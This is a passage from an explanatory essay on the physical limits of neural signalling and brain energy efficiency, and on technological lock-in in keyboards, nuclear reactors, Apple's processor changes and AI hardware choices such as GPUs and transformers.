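| Electrical cable | 150 million m/s | 1 nanosecond | 500 million |

High resistance makes the thinnest wires on a computer chip much slower than a good cable, but they are still far faster than axons.

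### What an impulse costs

Each impulse lets sodium into the cell, and pumps in its membrane use one molecule of ATP for every three sodium ions they push out. Receiving impulses takes energy too, because synapses work by letting ions into the next cell.

David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated how rodent grey matter divides its signalling energy in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). They assumed that an impulse lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium, as it does in the giant axon of the squid. Later recordings showed that neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only 1.24 times the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, revised the figures:

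| Use of signalling energy | 2001 estimate | 2012 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Impulses | 47% | 21% |
| Receiving signals at synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling chemical transmitters | About 6% | 9% |

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used the earlier budget to calculate how active the human cortex can afford to be. Human neurons have longer branches and more synapses than those of rats, so an impulse and its effects use 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. The rest of the calculation is as follows:

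1. The cortex uses 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute, about half of them for pumping ions.
2. Maintaining the resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10²¹. This leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for pumping out the ions that enter because of impulses.
3. That pumping takes 2.2 billion molecules per impulse, so the cortex can afford about 1.8 × 10¹¹ impulses a minute.
4. Shared among 19 billion neurons, this is 0.16 impulses per second each, or one every six seconds.

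A neuron that is sending a strong signal fires about 50 times per second. The cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to do this at any time, even if all the others are silent. If its neurons averaged 1.8 impulses per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 impulses per second it would use more than the whole body.

Lennie's average is somewhat too low because it relies on the squid's sodium figure. With the mammalian figure, each impulse takes about a quarter less energy, and the average rises to about 0.22 impulses per second. Even when Lennie chose every uncertain value to keep the energy per impulse low, the average was only 0.94 per second. Recordings also suggest low rates. According to Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant*, the commonly reported rates of 10 to 100 impulses per second describe only the most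 active 3 to 20 per cent of cortical neurons.

Low firing rates look like a trade-off between energy use and neural activity. By Lennie's figures, a tenfold increase in firing rates would raise the body's total energy use by about 10 per cent, and it might not improve thinking. Lennie cites models in which the most energy-efficient way to represent information keeps only 1 to 4 per cent of a group of neurons active.

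### Noise and the thinnest axon

Heat makes ion channels open and close at random. A thick axon has so many channels that the random openings have little effect, but in a very thin one a single open channel can shift the voltage enough to start a false impulse. For a steady current, the shift is proportional to 1/*d*^(3/2), where *d* is the axon's diameter. If one open channel shifts the voltage by 15 millivolts in an axon 0.1 micrometres thick, enough to trigger an impulse, it shifts the voltage by only about 0.5 millivolts in an axon ten times as thick.

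In 2005 Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated that false impulses make axons thinner than about 0.1 micrometres useless, and the thinnest known axons are about that thick. Axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres conduct reliably, according to *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*. Cell bodies face a similar limit. In simulations reported in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, isolated compartments less than 2 micrometres wide fired 30 false impulses per second, and would have been too small to hold the mitochondria needed to power them.

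Engineers could not remove this limit with minor changes to the design, because any channel that a small voltage can open is also sensitive to heat. They could use a different kind of switch, or they could raise the voltage, which would take more energy.

Synapses may be unreliable partly because of noise in the axon. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* suggests that small synapses amplify random differences in the arriving signal. Lennie assumed that half of all transmissions fail. Preventing these failures would double the energy used at synapses and raise the total energy for each impulse by about 60 per cent. An alternative is to use several synapses in parallel. If five synapses each fail half the time, independently, all five fail together only about 3 per cent of the time.

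Single neurons can be precise despite noise. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) point out that one fibre of the optic nerve can signal when an event happened to within a millisecond, and that one neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey can.

### How much better can ion signalling get?

Squid have no myelin, so they need very thick axons to send signals quickly. The giant axon that triggers a squid's escape is about half a millimetre thick and carries impulses at about 25 metres per second. A myelinated axon in a mammal only needs to be about 4 micrometres thick to reach that speed, which gives it less than a ten-thousandth of the cross-section. Part of the difference is due to the mammal's higher body temperature, but a squid still has no room for many giant axons.

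Myelin shows that selection can improve axons a great deal without changing how they signal. It evolved in the jawed vertebrates after their ancestors separated from those of lampreys, and similar sheaths evolved separately in some worms and crustaceans. Some shrimps have sheathed axons that conduct at about 200 metres per second, twice as fast as any in a mammal. *Making BREAD* adds that myelinated axons take up less space and have few ion channels along their length, so white matter uses less energy than grey matter. The early stages of myelin were probably useful too, since even a few layers of membrane reduce the charge that leaks from an axon. Squid therefore more likely lack myelin because of their particular history than because of a limit on cells in general.

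The squid axon also wastes energy because its potassium channels open before its sodium channels have shut, so the two currents partly cancel. The squid may never have needed to save this energy, because it uses the axon mainly for escape and the axon rarely fires. Mammalian neurons separate the currents better and have little left to save. If cortical neurons let in only the minimum sodium needed, impulses would use 19 per cent less energy, which is only 4 per cent of the cortex's signalling energy.

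Bird brains suggest that mammals could pack their neurons more densely. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and up to four times as many as rodents. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about a quarter as much as a rhesus monkey's, yet it has slightly more neurons in the pallium, the region that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. Signals also travel shorter distances between densely packed neurons.

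Bird neurons also seem to use less energy than mammalian ones. Kaya von Eugen, Onur Güntürkün and colleagues found in 2022 that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much sugar as a typical mammalian neuron. Nobody knows whether a bird neuron does as much work as a mammalian one, so the comparison does not prove that mammals waste space. But it shows that brains that use ion signalling can be more densely packed than ours.

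### Bacteria that conduct electrons

A metal wire conducts electrons, which move charge far more easily than ions do in water. Living cells can also build an electron conductor, so this is not a case of what Bostrom and Sandberg call fundamental inability. Cable bacteria, which Christian Pfeffer, Lars Peter Nielsen and colleagues described in 2012, live in the sea floor in chains up to several centimetres long, each made of thousands of cells. Cells deep in the mud take electrons from sulphide. The electrons then travel through protein fibres that run the length of the chain to cells near the surface, which pass them to oxygen.

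In 2019 Filip Meysman and colleagues measured conductivities as high as 79 siemens per centimetre in these fibres. That is roughly 8,000 times the conductivity of the fluid inside an axon, but copper is still about 7,500 times more conductive than the fibres.

A wire of this material would not automatically be faster than an axon. Before the voltage at the far end can change, the current has to charge the insulation along the whole length, which takes about

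*cL*²/(*σr*)

where *L* is the wire's length, *r* its radius, *σ* its conductivity and *c* the charge that each unit of insulation stores per volt. For a wire 15 cm long and 1 micrometre thick, with an ordinary cell membrane as insulation, the delay is about 57 milliseconds. A myelinated axon of the same thickness takes 25. If myelin reduced *c* a hundredfold, the delay would fall to about 0.6 milliseconds, so a living electronic wire could beat an axon if it had good insulation.

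An animal would also need a way to convert a flow of ions into a flow of electrons at one end of the wire, and a way for the electrons to trigger the release of a transmitter at the other. Cable bacteria have only part of this machinery. Their enzymes load and unload electrons, but the bacteria use the steady current to respire and are not known to use it for signals. Their fibres also lose conductivity in air.

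Neither a conducting fibre nor the converters could carry messages alone, so an animal with only one of them would use material and energy for no benefit. Even a complete electronic neuron would have to work with muscles, glands and other neurons that respond to ions, and its signals would arrive too early for circuits tuned to slow axons. These parts would therefore have to evolve together, across a fitness valley spanning many more than two mutations.

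A gradual route is hard to rule out. A conducting fibre inside an ordinary axon might speed up impulses slightly by lowering the axon's internal resistance, provided that charge could pass easily between the ions and the fibre. But no known animal has such a fibre, and a lineage would first have to evolve the proteins for it, whereas thickening an axon or wrapping it in membrane gives an advantage immediately.

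Ion signalling is a good solution for cells that have to grow, repair themselves and run on sugar. Natural selection also cannot easily replace it, because a lineage would have to evolve most of a new system before getting any benefit from it. Engineers who build a machine outside the body do not face this obstacle.

### Is the brain near its physical limits?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists hardware advantages that machines could have over brains: faster elements and internal communication, more elements and storage, greater reliability, and longer lifespans. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, whereas an ordinary processor runs through about 2 billion cycles per second, ten million times as many.

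The AI writer Jacob Cannell agrees in *Brain Efficiency* that brains are about a million times slower than computers. But he argues that they are about as energy-efficient as any practical computer of the kind people now build could be. If he is right, a machine that matches the brain's efficiency will have little room left for hardware improvement, which makes a sudden leap far beyond human ability less likely.

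The energy efficiency of computation is usually judged against Landauer's limit, which says that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026) calculates that, at this limit and at body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could erase 78 billion bits per neuron per second. A neuron that fires a few times a second, at about 2 bits per impulse, conveys far less than that.

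Cannell considers this yardstick too lenient. He argues that erasing a bit reliably takes up to 50 times the minimum and that wires lose energy over every nanometre. He also treats a synapse as a device that multiplies two numbers by letting through about 100,000 noisy charges. He gives a minimum of about 6,000 electronvolts (eV), a small unit of energy, for this multiplication.

These minimums can be compared with real energy use. Lennie's 2.4 billion ATP molecules per impulse are spread over 17,500 synapses, and each molecule supplies about half an electronvolt, which gives about 70,000 eV per synapse:

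| What a synapse is assumed to do | Minimum energy | Actual use compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit | 0.0185 eV | 4 million times |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally | 0.32 eV | 220,000 times |
| Multiply two 8-bit numbers with noisy charges | 6,000 eV | 12 times |

So the brain is either within about a factor of ten of its limit or more than a hundred thousand times above it, depending on what we assume a synapse has to do and how.

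The digital figure comes from *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil. It points out that no law of physics requires multiplication to use noisy charges. A device can also recover much of the energy that makes a bit reliable instead of losing it when the bit is erased. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using energy. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose this energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

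The physicist David Wolpert also expects the brain to be very far from the theoretical limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon.

Cannell's model of wires has fared worse than his broader argument. One critic described a real coaxial cable that would lose less energy than the model allows, though Cannell disputed the calculation. The organiser of a prize contest about the dispute wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he now thought the model "likely invalid", but still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. He described himself as a layman and had once given a talk on Cannell's view. A commenter on the same page made a more basic objection, that a count of synaptic events, unlike a computer's operations per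 second, does not measure how much useful work gets done, so even a brain whose every synapse was perfectly efficient might be using a wasteful method.

Cannell's argument is therefore reasonable for a machine that computes like a brain, with huge numbers of noisy charges, but it does not show that physics rules out much more efficient machines of other kinds.

### Energy per operation and speed

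Even if Cannell were right about efficiency, machines could be much faster than brains. Power is energy per operation multiplied by operations per second, so a machine with the same efficiency as a brain could run a thousand times faster on a thousand times the power. Cannell estimates that a brain-like computer would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster than a brain and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster.

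An animal could not supply that much energy or get rid of the heat. About three quarters of a litre of blood flows through the human brain each minute, and carrying away 20 watts warms that blood by less than half a degree. At a thousand times the power, the blood would have to warm by more than 400 degrees. Cannell also argues that a much smaller brain would overheat because it would have less surface to lose heat from. A commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objected that Cannell's temperatures assume cooling by radiation, whereas blood cools a brain and air or liquid cools a chip.

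A data centre can buy electricity and cooling. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one commenter doubted that efficiency matters much for AI, even if a machine used a thousand times as much power as a brain of similar ability. Such a machine would use about 20 kilowatts, which costs 2 dollars an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

But when power is fixed, speed competes with other uses of that power. Cannell argues that a learning system does better with a large memory that it reads slowly than with a small one that it reads quickly. He notes that the brain's storage roughly matches the compressed sensory input of a lifetime, and doubts that this is a coincidence. Zheng and Meister, by contrast, estimate that a brain needs far less storage than it may have. They put its capacity at up to 50 terabytes, but calculate that a century of nonstop learning at a memory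 champion's pace, plus the whole genome, would come to only about 5 gigabytes.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's low estimate of what people learn comes from measurements of behaviour. A fast typist copies about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cube blindfolded inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits per second. Other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for choosing between responses to 30–50 for recognising objects.

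The senses take in far more information than behaviour uses. A cone in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Behaviour uses about one hundred-millionth of the information the senses collect. A single cortical neuron that fires a few times a second transmits about as many bits per second as a person's entire behaviour.

Critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what the body does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including unconscious control of movement would give a vastly higher rate, though he accepted the figure for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a stake in the question, calculates that describing human posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, read ten times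 a second. This calculation treats every joint and every reading as independent, but joints move together and posture changes little in a tenth of a second, so the true figure must be much lower.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) stresses that Zheng and Meister's rate counts only differences that change the result of a task. Pressing a key slightly harder while typing doesn't count, because the text stays the same. The estimate therefore measures how fast people make choices that matter to a task, but gives little information about how much computation each choice requires.

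Slow axons cannot be the whole explanation, since the eye and the early visual areas handle huge amounts of information with the same kind of signal. They process all parts of the image at once, whereas people seem to think about only one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that this may date from the first nervous systems, which steered an animal towards food or away from danger. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it did not need to make several decisions at once, and human thought may have inherited this arrangement. This is still only a hypothesis, but it would be a case of path dependence in how the brain is organised rather than in its signals.

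If every process in a brain ran a thousand times faster, the person would presumably manage about 10,000 bits per second. Replacing only the axons would achieve much less, because synapses and cell bodies would still take milliseconds to respond and thoughts would still be processed one at a time.

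## Keyboards, reactors and processors: lock-in among engineered things

Unlike natural selection, engineers can plan for a benefit that arrives only once a new system is complete. Yet old designs can persist in technology too. Most people who type in English still use a keyboard layout that its makers had worked out by 1873 for a machine whose parts jammed. Economists call it lock-in when a design persists because the people who would have to switch would lose more than they gained.

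### Arthur's model

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur's 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. It deals with increasing returns, where a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a track gauge when more of its connecting lines use the same one.

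In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half of them are of type R and naturally prefer A, while the other half are of type S and prefer B. Nobody can predict the order in which they arrive. The values below are invented:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
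| Type R | 10 + 2 for each existing user of A | 7 + 2 for each existing user of B |
| Type S | 3 + 2 for each existing user of A | 10 + 2 for each existing user of B |

If everybody ends up with the same technology, B is better by 2 points per person on average. At first, people follow their natural preferences. But once A leads by four users, its extra 8 points outweigh the 7 by which type S prefers B, so both types choose A. Once B leads by two users, its extra 4 points outweigh type R's preference of 3, and both types choose B. In either case the leader's advantage then keeps growing. Here the same eight people arrive in two different orders:

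| Arrival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | R | R | S | R | R | R | S | S |
| Choice | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | A |
| Second order | R | S | S | S | R | R | R | R |
| Choice | A | B | B | B | B | B | B | B |

Before lock-in, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* uses this likeness to calculate A's chance of winning. A, the worse technology, wins if it gets four ahead before B gets two ahead, and the chance of that is 2/(2 + 4), or one in three.

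A small subsidy cannot undo the result for long. When A leads by 50 users, a person of type S values A 93 points more than B, so only a subsidy worth more than 93 points would make that person choose B. Under diminishing returns, each new user would make a technology less attractive, for example by driving up the price of a scarce material. People would then choose whichever technology was behind, and A and B would each end up with about half the market.

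Arthur showed in the 1983 version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that lock-in does not require chance. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, A is worth 10 points plus 1 per existing user, and B is worth 8 plus 2 per existing user. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards. The eleventh gets 20 points, but would have got 28 from B if the first ten had chosen it. As in an adaptive walk, each step is the best one available, but the sequence ends on the lower peak.

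The model leaves out much of what businesses do. Nobody in it owns a technology, so nobody can sell B cheaply at first and recover the loss later. People also cannot switch once they have chosen. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of a market staying with an inferior product. But their participants chose again in every round and did not have to relearn a skill to switch products.

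### QWERTY and the typing trials

The keyboard became economists' main example of lock-in after Paul David told its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter whose metal typebars clashed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He rearranged its alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the clashes. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and moved the R to the top row so that salesmen could quickly type "TYPE WRITER" using only that row. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was about as good a solution to a serious but temporary problem as its designers could have found.

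The problem soon went away. Rival machines without typebars used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, was enough to write over 70 per cent of English words. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on the layout. David gives three reasons:

- A typewriter was worth little to an office without typists who knew its layout.
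- Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to buy, and each new machine made the layout more attractive to learn.
- Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could cheaply change theirs.

Manufacturers therefore adapted their machines to the typists. David called this standardisation on "the wrong system". He cited a US Navy trial of the keyboard that August Dvorak, an education professor, patented in the 1930s. The trial supposedly showed that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

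Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's keyboard. Their article *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes the trials. In the Navy trial, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 retrained on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. But the Navy averaged four tests to get the QWERTY group's starting speed and used only the first test for the Dvorak group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The Dvorak group would still have been ahead after correcting for this, but nobody knows whether the groups were comparable. Dvorak, who stood to profit from the keyboard's patent, reportedly ran the trial himself.

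Earle Strong, who made that report, led a more careful trial for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Though the groups were small, this is good evidence against retraining experienced typists, but much weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn.

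Later studies mostly give Dvorak a small advantage. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had the same people type on both keyboards, and *How bad is QWERTY really*, a review on the forum LessWrong, covers two other attempts to separate the layout from the typist's experience:

| Study | Method | Result for Dvorak |
|---|---|---|
| Western Electric, 1973 | Six typists retrained for 104 hours | 2.6% faster than their old speed |
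| Kinkead, 1975 | Timed letter pairs typed by 22 people, then recalculated for Dvorak | 2.6% less time |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists retrained for 100 hours | At best 2.4% slower than their old speed |
| West, 1998 | Eight typists typed common letter pairs on both keyboards | 4.0% faster |
| Cho, 2014 | 15 people typed nonsense that reproduced the keystrokes of each layout | About 5% faster |

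The two retraining studies had no group that practised QWERTY for the same time, so extra practice may explain part of their results. Timing letter pairs misses anything that depends on longer sequences. Still, a Dvorak advantage of 3 to 5 per cent fits most of the evidence, far below the 20 to 40 per cent that Apple once advertised.

At 5 per cent, someone who types for an hour a day would save about 18 hours a year. If retraining takes a hundred hours, they would need five and a half years to make up that time. At 2.6 per cent, they would need more than ten.

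These figures matter because an old standard can persist without anybody making a mistake. Suppose a better standard gives each user 5 points, but learning it takes away 3 and being its only user takes away another 4. Anyone who switches alone loses 2 points, so nobody switches, even though everyone would gain 2 if they all switched together. The statistician's notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes this kind of market as stable but inefficient. If learning takes away 6 points instead, people lose even if they all switch together. For experienced typists, QWERTY is now close to this second case. A computer can change its layout in seconds, so being the only Dvorak user is a small disadvantage, yet few people switch. Beginners have to learn some layout anyway, so they do lose a little by learning QWERTY instead of Dvorak.

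Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the popular story that QWERTY won because its champion won a single contest in Cincinnati in 1888. They found newspaper reports of many contests. At one in New York a week later, the top three typists were within two words per minute of one another, and typists on a rival machine, the Caligraph, claimed records of their own. This refutes the single-contest story, but David's explanation needs only a small early lead. Liebowitz and Margolis add that resoldering a typewriter to a new layout cost five dollars in the 1930s, so a better keyboard could have competed. But cheap conversion is also part of David's explanation, since it let makers of other keyboards abandon their layouts.

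### The light-water reactor

Choosing the wrong power station would be far more expensive than choosing the wrong keyboard. A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat and usually a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the atoms that split easily. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, which absorbs far fewer neutrons, so they can run on natural uranium. Britain and France began with reactors that used graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant. More than four fifths of the world's power reactors now use light water.

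The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light-water reactors came to dominate the market because they started first, although many considered them inferior. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and paid for most of the early development. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* recounts how Admiral Hyman Rickover's team adapted a naval design for a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and had the station running in less than four years. The American government promoted the technology in Europe with cheap enriched uranium. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold a series of plants at fixed prices and lost heavily, but gained experience and customers. France gave up its gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. By the time other designs were ready to compete, builders, regulators and fuel suppliers knew light water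 best.

It is disputed whether light water was worse. In figures up to 1987, heavy-water plants produced a larger share of their maximum output, partly because operators can refuel them without shutting them down. Cowan acknowledged that these figures did not allow for differences in regulation. When he compared averages for each country, light water looked much better, though still worse than heavy water. American light-water plants produced under 60 per cent of their maximum output in the early 1980s and have since reached about 90 per cent. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* gives much of the credit to competition in electricity markets, which suggests that poor management had held the plants back more than the reactor design had. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, by a pro-nuclear blogger, argues that later experience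 justified much of the early optimism.

The improvement does not settle the question, because a technology with increasing returns should improve as people use it. No other design has been used nearly as much, so nobody knows how good the others would have become. The case also fits Arthur's model only loosely. The Navy had good reasons for its choice, and a few governments and large companies made most of the other decisions. Early events favoured one design for reasons that had little to do with power stations, but those events were not random.

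### How Apple changed processors

Apple has switched its Macintosh computers to a new family of processors three times. A processor carries out only the commands in its own instruction set, so a program built for one family will not run on another. The first Macintosh, in 1984, had a Motorola 68000 processor. Apple moved to PowerPC processors in 1994, to Intel processors in 2006, and to its own processors, based on the Arm instruction set, in 2020. Each switch could have left customers who bought a new machine unable to run any of their existing programs.

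Apple avoided this with software that translated the old instructions into new ones. Rosetta 2, the version for the latest change, translates most of a program before it first runs and the rest while it runs. In an early benchmark, translated programs ran at nearly 80 per cent of the speed of programs built for the new processor. On single-core tests, that was still faster than any earlier Macintosh. Developers could also distribute one file containing versions of a program for both processors.

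Translation removed most of the disadvantage of switching alone. The first buyers of Arm-based Macs could run nearly all existing programs, and developers gained a reason to rebuild those programs as more people bought the new machines. Once enough developers had done so, Apple could remove the translator, as it did with the first Rosetta in 2011. Programs that nobody had updated then stopped working.

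Good translation is not always available. In 2001 Intel introduced Itanium, a new kind of processor that ran existing PC programs slowly. Its rival AMD extended the old instruction set instead, and Intel soon had to adopt the extension. Apple also controlled both the computer and its operating system, so it could set a date for everyone to move, which no company could do for typewriters.

### Coordination and survival

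Technological lock-in comes mainly from the effort of switching and the need for coordination, while biological lock-in comes mainly from fitness valleys and development. A Dvorak keyboard works as soon as it is made, but other people's habits and the time it takes to learn limit its adoption. An animal born with a good, complete reversed retina could benefit at once, whatever eyes its neighbours had, but its ancestors would have had to survive with every intermediate form.

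The division isn't perfect. In many snail species, individuals whose shells coil in the rarer direction have difficulty mating, so a population tends to keep whichever direction is common. Snarkmarket's *Path-Dependence, Increasing Returns, and Technological Competition* (2009) quotes Arthur comparing lock-in to the founder effect in genetics, in which a new population inherits whatever variants its few founders happened to carry.

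Engineers can escape lock-in in ways that a lineage can't, such as by building a prototype at a loss. Apple revealed in 2005 that it had secretly kept a version of its operating system running on Intel processors for five years, with no customers for it. Animals with a partly evolved electronic nerve would have to compete with their rivals in every generation. But taking a loss can also create lock-in, as it did with the reactors sold below cost.

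Engineers can also copy from an unrelated design. Apple moved the Macintosh to the Arm instruction set, which came from a British maker of home computers and which Apple had already used in phones for more than a decade. Bacteria sometimes acquire useful genes from other species, but a vertebrate cannot copy the layout of an octopus's eye. Copying does not always favour the better design, since even the makers of typewriters without typebars copied QWERTY.

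Engineers can also keep an old design in use alongside a new one, as Apple did by selling some Intel machines until 2023. Gene duplication gives a lineage a similar spare for a single protein, but an embryo has no spare copy of the process that folds the optic cup or forms the arches of the throat.

Even for engineers, the difficulty of a change depends on who has to adapt. One team can write a translator that works on millions of computers, but every typist has to retrain to switch keyboard layouts. Apple changed the Macintosh's processor three times and kept selling it with a QWERTY keyboard.

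## Chips, transformers and gradient descent: what binds the designers of AI

Apple could change its processors because translated programs ran acceptably well on the new ones. In AI research, by contrast, a method that works well on one kind of chip may be too slow to use on another, and researchers then tend to drop it. Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas have often succeeded because they suited the available chips and software, whether or not they were better than their rivals.

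Hooker's main example is the neural network. It multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. Most of this computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of many simple calculations that can run at the same time. Researchers had the main algorithms by 1989, but deep networks did not gain wide acceptance until the 2010s. Ordinary processors handled instructions largely one after another and fetched data through a single narrow channel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games, do the same simple operation on many numbers at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. According to Hooker, another team did the same task a year later with two cores and four GPUs.

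Programming languages mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used Lisp and Prolog, which suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write. Some groups built special chips for neural networks, but had too few customers to pay for improved versions. Millions of gamers paid for improvements to GPUs. Deep learning then adopted these chips, which had been developed for another purpose, much as the lung in Jacob's example evolved from part of the gullet.

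### The transformer and its rivals

In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, an architecture (arrangement of layers and connections) that nearly all large language models now use in some form. Earlier language networks read a text one word at a time, and much of a GPU sat idle because each step needed the result of the previous one. During training, a transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, an operation called attention. The number of pairs grows with the square of the passage's length, from a million for a thousand words to a trillion for a million words, but GPUs do this arithmetic quickly.

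The transformer probably owes part of its success to GPUs, but that does not make it a worse design. Any machine whose parts are limited in speed has to work in parallel to do a lot in a short time, as the brain does. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on other hardware. Capsule networks, a 2017 proposal meant to help computers recognise objects from unfamiliar angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on GPUs, and they never caught on. The idea may have been good and failed because it ran so badly on GPUs, or it may not have been good enough for anyone to adapt chips to it.

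Recent rivals have done better. Hybrid models keep some attention layers and replace the rest with layers that summarise earlier text in a fixed amount of memory. Text diffusion models start from a blank or scrambled passage and refine many words at once. Their developers reported these results in 2025:

| Model | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Nemotron-H | Hybrid | Up to 3 times as fast as transformers of similar size, with similar or better accuracy |
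| Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear | Hybrid, with one attention layer in four | Up to 6 times as fast on very long texts, with up to 75 per cent less memory for earlier text |
| Inception's Mercury Coder | Text diffusion | Up to 10 times as fast as other fast models of comparable quality |

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned to transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. The chips do not rule diffusion out, since Mercury Coder, a diffusion model that still contains a transformer, runs very fast on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. The inventors of Mamba, a rival to the transformer, had to adapt it to the same chips before it could compete. In 2024 they redesigned it around matrix multiplication, which made its main layer two to eight times as fast on GPUs. Nemotron-H relies on the resulting layers, called Mamba-2. Researchers can replace the transformer fairly easily, but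 replacing matrix multiplication would be much harder.

### Chips, code and contracts

Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), instead of GPUs. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. These chips give AI developers a wider choice of supplier, but they specialise in matrix multiplication even more than GPUs do, so they do little to widen the range of methods developers can use.

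Software also restricts the choice of supplier. Much AI code depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and on libraries that programmers have tuned for it since 2007. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Google was trying to make TPUs work better with PyTorch, the most popular AI library. AI may make switching easier by rewriting code, because a computer can easily check whether the new code is correct and fast. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies an AI system to TPU code for calculating with encrypted data, a task very different from the chip's usual work.

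Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million over two to three years, and noted that this makes economic sense only if people will use the chip for more than three years. Chip designers therefore favour established methods. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Spending on this scale brings increasing returns like those in Arthur's model, because each chip sold helps to pay for better chips and software. But most of the money buys buildings, electricity and chips that could also run a hybrid or a diffusion model. A method that needed a different kind of chip would have to compete with all this investment.

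Researchers can also influence the chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, which helps create a market for it.

### What engineers choose and what training finds

Engineers choose a model's architecture, training data and objective (the quantity that training should improve), but not its weights, which number hundreds of billions or more in a large model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, instead of designing something from scratch.

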